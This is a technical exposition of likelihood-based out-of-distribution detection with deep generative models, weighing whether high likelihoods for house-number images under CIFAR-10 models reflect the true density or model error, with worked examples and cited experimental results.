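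The start of the loop may be surprising, but only briefly. Suppose the text begins with 200 tokens like those of the parts list, and the start of the loop then adds 60 bits more surprisal than expected. After 1,000 more tokens of repetition with ε at 0.001, Z is about 1.1, so the text passes. Its surprisal averages only 0.7 bits per token, far below that of a normal parts list, but subtracting the baseline removes this difference.

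The same thing happens with real models. Mudireddy and colleagues note that very long texts from their models could be ungrammatical and repetitive, but that the surprisal still followed the conditional entropies. The model generated those texts, so they are inliers by definition and should pass the test. But a similar text from another source would be just as likely to pass.

One remedy is to treat the average conditional entropy as a second statistic and check whether its value is common among inliers, as density of states estimation does for the log-likelihood. This check would detect the loop if the inliers were all parts lists. If they also included boilerplate, with 0.47 bits per token, a text with 0.7 bits per token would be much harder to tell apart from the inliers.

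## Whether the fault lies in the test or in the model

Models trained on CIFAR-10 assign high likelihoods to images of house numbers, and researchers explain this in two ways. According to the true-density explanation, these images also have a high density under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 photographs, but they occupy so little volume that their total probability is almost zero. If so, the model is right and Bishop's threshold rule is the wrong test. Under the model-error explanation, the true density at these images is very low or zero, so the model's high likelihoods are wrong.

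The true density of a photograph is unknown, so the arguments on both sides are indirect. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, argue that the failures come from model error.

### No test works against every outlier

A single-point test reduces each point to one number, its score. Zhang and colleagues prove that for practically any score, some outliers are indistinguishable from inliers. Such outliers can be constructed by drawing inliers and replacing each with another point that has the same score. If many points share each score, the replacements can have a very different distribution from the inliers but the same distribution of scores. The test then flags both groups at the same rate at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5, even if it uses the exact inlier density.

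In one example, the inliers follow a standard Gaussian with two coordinates, and the score is the log-density. One outlier source takes draws from this Gaussian and flips the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two signs differ. Another moves each draw onto the diagonal, where the coordinates are equal, without changing its distance from the origin. The log-density depends only on that distance, so it has the same distribution for both kinds of outlier as for the inliers. Tests that use only the log-density, including the two-sided test, therefore cannot distinguish these outliers from inliers.

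Other tests can detect these outliers. Checking whether the coordinates are equal flags every point on the diagonal and practically no inliers. Outliers from the sign-flipping source are harder to detect because half of the inliers also have matching signs, so the best possible single-point test has an AUROC of 0.75. Detection is much easier with a batch, since 20 inliers would all have matching signs only about once in a million batches.

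Two tests can therefore be ranked only for a specified family of outliers. This result applies equally to the true-density and model-error explanations.

### What overlapping supports imply

The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of points where its density is above zero. If images of house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, they lie within its support. Zhang and colleagues consider this implausible and point out two consequences.

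One argument against the true-density explanation is that every test has some chance of error if outliers sometimes fall where inliers can also fall. But this chance can be negligible. In the earlier example of Gaussian outliers with half the inliers' variance, both supports cover the whole space, yet a threshold on the distance from the origin can keep both error rates below 10^(−39). Overlap alone therefore doesn't make the explanation implausible.

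The other consequence is that a wrong model can detect outliers better than a perfect one. If the outliers have density q, a model proportional to p(x)/q(x), if it can be normalized, makes Bishop's rule the best possible test, even though the model misrepresents the inliers. Zhang and colleagues also showed this with trained models. They treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true distribution and trained a second Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The second model fitted new samples worse than the first, at 3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45, but it was better at detecting CelebA faces as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

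The same thing happens in one dimension. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) gives an example with inliers from a Gaussian with mean 0 and outliers from one with mean 2, both with variance 1. The correct model has an AUROC of 0.86. Moving the model's mean towards minus infinity raises the AUROC to 0.92, because the test then flags large values and ignores small ones. This is odd behaviour for a model of the inliers, but it follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma when a test uses p alone and the outliers are not evenly spread. Because the weakness is in the test, the example is little evidence against the true-density explanation.

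If the inlier and outlier distributions have disjoint supports, a perfect model gives every outlier a density of zero and every inlier a positive density. Bishop's rule then has an AUROC of 1, and any failure must come from the model.

### The typical set as one choice among many

Tests based on the typical set rely on that set being small while holding nearly all the probability. Zhang and colleagues object that other sets have the same two properties. For example, if a coin that lands heads with probability 0.75 is tossed 100 times, the typical set contains the sequence of 75 heads followed by 25 tails but not the sequence of 100 heads. Replacing the first sequence with the second gives a set of the same size with a slightly higher probability, because 100 heads is 3^25, or about 850 billion, times as probable as the sequence it replaces.

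Using the new set would arbitrarily mark 75 heads followed by 25 tails as an outlier. Zhang and colleagues argue that the typical set's exclusion of 100 heads is just as arbitrary. The typical set's distinguishing feature is that its members have similar probabilities, but finding outliers does not require this.

The objection is correct if only the inliers are known, but knowing something about the outliers can justify the choice. For example, if a faulty machine sometimes reports heads whatever the coin does, a test should flag 100 heads in a row, even if that is the most probable single sequence.

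### How a good generator can rank outliers first

The model-error explanation has to account for models that generate convincing photographs and never a house number. Zhang and colleagues do this with a small example. Suppose there are a million possible inliers, all equally probable, and 10,000 possible outliers with a true probability of zero. A model moves 1% of the probability from the inliers to the outliers and spreads it evenly:

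- Each inlier now has probability 0.99/1,000,000, or 0.99 × 10^(−6).
- Each outlier has probability 0.01/10,000, or 10^(−6).

Every outlier now has a higher likelihood than every inlier, although the inliers' surprisal has risen only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. With fewer outliers, this takes even less probability. For 100 outliers, it takes one part in 10,000, and the inliers' surprisal rises only to 13.8156 nats.

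Sets of images can differ in size far more than this. Zhang and colleagues note that many more combinations of pixel values give a textured pattern than a smooth one, so the support of SVHN is probably much smaller than that of CIFAR-10. In the 2018 results, Glow needs on average about 1,020 more bits to encode a house number when trained on CIFAR-10 than when trained on SVHN. If the SVHN model were exact, all house numbers were equally probable, and each needed the same number of extra bits, the CIFAR-10 model would give the whole set of house numbers a probability of roughly 2^(−1,020). Nobody would ever see the model generate one, and removing this probability would not measurably change the model's likelihood on CIFAR-10 photographs.

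Training does little to correct such errors because maximum likelihood heavily penalizes a model only for giving training images too little density. Excess density elsewhere matters only because it uses up some of the total probability, and a tiny region uses almost none. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a flow to assign lower density to known outliers. Zhang and colleagues did the same with PixelCNN++ and found no loss of likelihood on inliers. So the same kind of network can fit CIFAR-10 equally well with or without high density at those outliers, but ordinary training produces a model with high density there.

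### Why two-sided tests help anyway

Two-sided tests often detect images of house numbers as outliers, and some researchers took this as support for the true-density explanation. Zhang and colleagues instead attribute it to model error. Suppose a model mistakenly gives outliers too much density, while new inliers score much like the training data. The outliers' scores are then further from the training average than the new inliers' scores are, so a test based on that distance detects them. A test that flags rare log-likelihood values, as density of states estimation does, corrects for the same error more precisely.

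They explain likelihood ratios similarly. When the baseline is another deep model, it may overrate the same outliers, and subtraction removes the shared error.

These tests would work in much the same way if the high densities were correct, so their success does not favour either explanation. In a more extreme example, Kim and Yoon compare each image with a stored collection of inliers and perturb it more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers the likelihood of outliers. The method still works when the flow receives only noise instead of the image. The result then depends on the comparison with the stored inliers, not on the flow's density at house numbers.

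### Changing coordinates under a perfect model

Le Lan and Dinh argue that density tests can fail even when the model is exactly right. They note that an image file is only one way to represent a scene. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information, so it should not change which points count as outliers under a perfect model. Density tests violate this principle because the density falls where the new coordinates spread points apart and rises where they bring them together.

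They give three constructions for distributions whose density is positive everywhere:

- **Uniform density.** Replace each coordinate by its cumulative probability given the earlier coordinates. For a one-dimensional standard Gaussian, this moves 0 to 0.5 and 4 to 0.99997. The new density is 1 everywhere, so neither a one-sided nor a two-sided test can distinguish any points.
- **Any chosen ranking.** Pick a positive score s(x), bounded away from zero, and stretch the last coordinate by the factor p(x)/s(x). The new density is p(x) divided by this factor, which is s(x). A suitable s makes any chosen region look atypical.
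- **A swap within one distribution.** In two or more dimensions, a twist confined to a small region can exchange an inlier and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. Training a model to map data to a standard Gaussian therefore doesn't determine which points land near the centre.

The problem also arises in ordinary pixel values. In one example, about one pixel in 1,000 is nearly white, one in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, and the rest are shades of black. A viewer would pick out the white pixels. But the black shades fill a volume 1,000 times as large as the white ones, so black and white have the same density, and both density tests flag only the dark grey.

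The argument about coordinates applies to densities but not to the probabilities of images with discrete pixel values. PixelCNN assigns such probabilities and still ranks house numbers above CIFAR-10 photographs, so the choice of coordinates cannot explain the whole effect. Le Lan and Dinh reply that the choice of which inputs count as distinct is also arbitrary. For example, merging similar colours or splitting a text into different tokens changes the probabilities.

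### Whether the supports are disjoint

Zhang and colleagues answer that a point outside the support of a distribution stays outside it after any invertible change of coordinates. If images of house numbers lie outside the support of CIFAR-10, a perfect model gives them zero density in every representation, so no change of coordinates can rank them above an inlier. Zhang and colleagues think these images do lie outside the support, because they would not expect to draw a house number from CIFAR-10 even with infinitely many samples.

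Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical. They note that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to either data set makes its density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. This happens because Gaussian noise has unlimited range. Noise that stays within the small cell around each stored value leaves two sets of images disjoint if they share no stored image.

Zhang and colleagues concede that the assumption of disjoint supports cannot be tested. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. If none of 60,000 independent draws is a house number, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the probability of drawing a house number is below about 1 in 20,000. No feasible sample would be large enough to distinguish a probability of zero from a probability of 2^(−1,020).

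But the explanations differ in how high the true density is at house numbers, and we can infer little about that from overlapping supports. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one grey level to CIFAR-10, and every possible CIFAR-10 photograph differs from a particular house number by at least 20 grey levels per coordinate (root mean square). The noisy distribution has a positive density at that house number, but its log density there is at least 3,072 × 20²/2, or about 614,000 nats, below the peak log density of the noise around a single photograph. By comparison, the surprisal of CIFAR-10 photographs under Glow averages only about 7,400 nats. Bishop's rule with the true density would therefore flag the house number even though the supports overlap completely. So the model-error explanation requires only that the true density be low at house numbers, which is a weaker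 assumption than disjoint supports.

### An experiment with a known true density

Because the true density was unavailable, Wang and colleagues generated their own data. They trained a variational autoencoder with a 64-dimensional code on CIFAR-10 and treated its distribution as the true one. They then trained a PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model on 80,000 of its samples. In an energy-based model, a network gives each image a number called its energy, and the density is proportional to e^(−energy).

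Wang and colleagues created outliers by setting half of the code's coordinates to zero before generating an image. This moves the code towards the centre of its Gaussian and raises its log-density by 16 nats on average. As expected, the outliers tended to have a higher density than ordinary samples under the true distribution, which the researchers approximated with a lower bound. Both trained models also scored the outliers higher. PixelCNN++ separated the two groups clearly, but under the energy-based model their scores overlapped far more than under the true distribution.

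Researchers had praised energy-based models for giving house numbers low likelihoods. In the experiment, however, such a model underestimated a real gap, so low likelihoods for outliers do not prove that a model is accurate. Wang and colleagues attribute the error to the model's built-in biases, which affect densities far from the data more than the limited training data do. They could not run the reverse experiment, with the energy-based model as the true distribution, because sampling from it relies on ad hoc shortcuts.

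The experiment shows that a trained model can correctly rank outliers above inliers. But the researchers chose outliers that were likely to have a high true density, and it is disputed whether house numbers also have one.

### Intrinsic dimension

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model can assign high density but negligible probability to the same kind of image. Images probably lie close to surfaces with far fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. The local intrinsic dimension of an image is the number of independent directions in which it can change while staying on such a surface. This number is small for a picture of a smooth wall and large for a picture of foliage.

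Their example is a model in three dimensions made of two well-separated Gaussians. The inlier Gaussian has standard deviation σ in two directions and a much smaller ε in the third. The outlier Gaussian has σ in one direction and ε in two, and the model gives it only a small share δ of the probability. The ratio of the outlier's peak density to the inlier's is approximately

δσ/ε

With σ = 1, δ = 10^(−6) and ε = 10^(−9), the outlier peak is 1,000 times as dense as the inlier peak, but the model generates an outlier only once in a million draws. Each additional dimension that the outliers lack multiplies the density ratio by σ/ε. The effect requires the outliers to have fewer dimensions than the inliers. If they had more, they would fill a larger volume, so a high density there would give them a large probability, and the model would generate them.

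Kamkari and colleagues therefore accept a point only if both its likelihood and its intrinsic dimension are high. For a flow, they estimate the dimension by counting the directions in which the map from the Gaussian to images stretches space by more than a set amount. The table gives AUROCs for a test that flags points on low likelihood alone and for this dual test.

| Trained on | Outliers | Flow, likelihood | Flow, dual test | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, dual test |
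|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The dual test has an advantage in this comparison because its AUROC uses the best pair of thresholds for each false positive rate. Finding that pair requires examples of the outliers, so a user without them would do somewhat worse.

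Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, because their models also gave outliers higher likelihoods than images the models had generated themselves. A model fits its own samples perfectly, so for those samples the fault lies in the test. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, because in their example with a million inliers, 99% of the model's samples are inliers, and each of these is less probable than every outlier.

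The two accounts agree more than they seem to. Kamkari and colleagues find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, and they expect the true density at the outliers to be near zero. If so, the high density that the model assigns there is an error, confined to a region with negligible probability. Intrinsic dimension explains how a model can make such a large error in density and still produce good samples.

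### Models trained on a single image

The most direct recent evidence for model error is in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026). They ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by likelihood under several models and found that simpler images consistently had higher likelihoods. To find out how much of this ranking comes from the training data, they trained some new models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest likelihood, which were the most complex, and others on only the single lowest-likelihood image. The table gives the rank correlation between each new model's ranking and the ranking from full training, at two checkpoints. iGPT, one of the models, is a language-model network that predicts pixels.

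| Model | Untrained | Most complex 10% | One complex image |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 |
| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 |

Either the test or the model could explain the results for the most complex 10%. Like the origin of a standard Gaussian, simple images could have a high true density without appearing in the training set. The results for a single image are harder to blame on the test. A source that always produces the same image gives every other image a probability of zero, so the data provide no reason to rank the others by simplicity. Yet iGPT and Glow still ranked them that way, so the ranking must come from the network and how it learns.

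By contrast, PixelCNN++ trained on one image seemed to rank test images by how closely they resembled that image in colour and texture. So not every network ranks simple images higher regardless of its training data.

The experiment also changes how to interpret agreement between models. The density model of Guth and colleagues gave nearly the same log-likelihoods when trained on two separate sets of images. In the study by Lu and colleagues, that model's ranking of CIFAR-10 images correlated at 0.89 with the ranking from PixelCNN++. Such agreement could mean that both models are close to the true density, but it could also come from a shared bias toward simple images.

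Lu and colleagues also tested the pixel-variance argument that Nalisnick and colleagues proposed in 2018. They added noise that raised the pixel variance of SVHN only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, far below CIFAR-10's 0.06262. The likelihood of the house numbers nevertheless fell below that of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Total pixel variance therefore cannot explain the ranking. A second-order formula that includes correlations between pixels might explain it, because the noise adds variance to fine details, where a smooth image has almost none.

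None of this establishes the true density of the CIFAR-10 distribution at images of house numbers. If a network assigns high likelihood to simple images whatever data it was trained on, its high likelihood for house numbers is poor evidence that the true density there is high, although it could be. Lu and colleagues say that why networks do this remains an open problem.

### What non-concentration explains

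Both explanations can account for high-scoring outliers even when the inliers' log-likelihoods concentrate. Under the true-density explanation, the outliers fall in a small volume where the density is high, as in the half-variance Gaussian, where the inliers' log-likelihoods concentrate tightly. Under the model-error explanation, the outliers score high because the model puts density in the wrong place. In the example with a million inliers, they all have the same log-likelihood.

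The remedy depends partly on how widely the inliers' log-likelihoods are spread. If they had no spread at all, a two-sided test would catch every outlier, even if the surprisals differed by only 0.01 nats. But the log-likelihoods of ImageNet photographs have a standard deviation of about 3,800 nats, so an outlier's score can be wrong by thousands of nats and still fall within the normal range. Under the true-density explanation, the same spread hides outliers whose scores are correct. A perfect model would then make Bishop's rule work only if the true density were lower at the outliers than at nearly all inliers.

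The earlier bound on likelihood ratios makes it unlikely that model error created the spread. Applied to the ratio of the model's density to the true density, the bound implies that a properly normalized model overstates an inlier's log-density by k nats or more with probability at most e^(−k). Overstatements of more than a few nats are therefore rare, although the model can understate the log-density by any amount.

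If the true log-likelihoods of photographs concentrated around one value, nearly all the model's surprisals would have to lie at or above the true entropy. In Guth and colleagues' fit for ImageNet, the simplest 5% of images have surprisals below about 1.7 bits per dimension, so the true entropy could be no higher than that. The average surprisal is 4.2 bits per dimension, which would exceed the true entropy by at least about 2.5 bits. That is possible, since nobody knows the true entropy and the model is only approximately normalized, but it would be a very large error for a model that fits about as well as the best alternatives.

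The bound applies only to draws from the inlier distribution. A normalized model can overstate the log-density of a house-number image by thousands of nats if the inlier distribution almost never produces such images.
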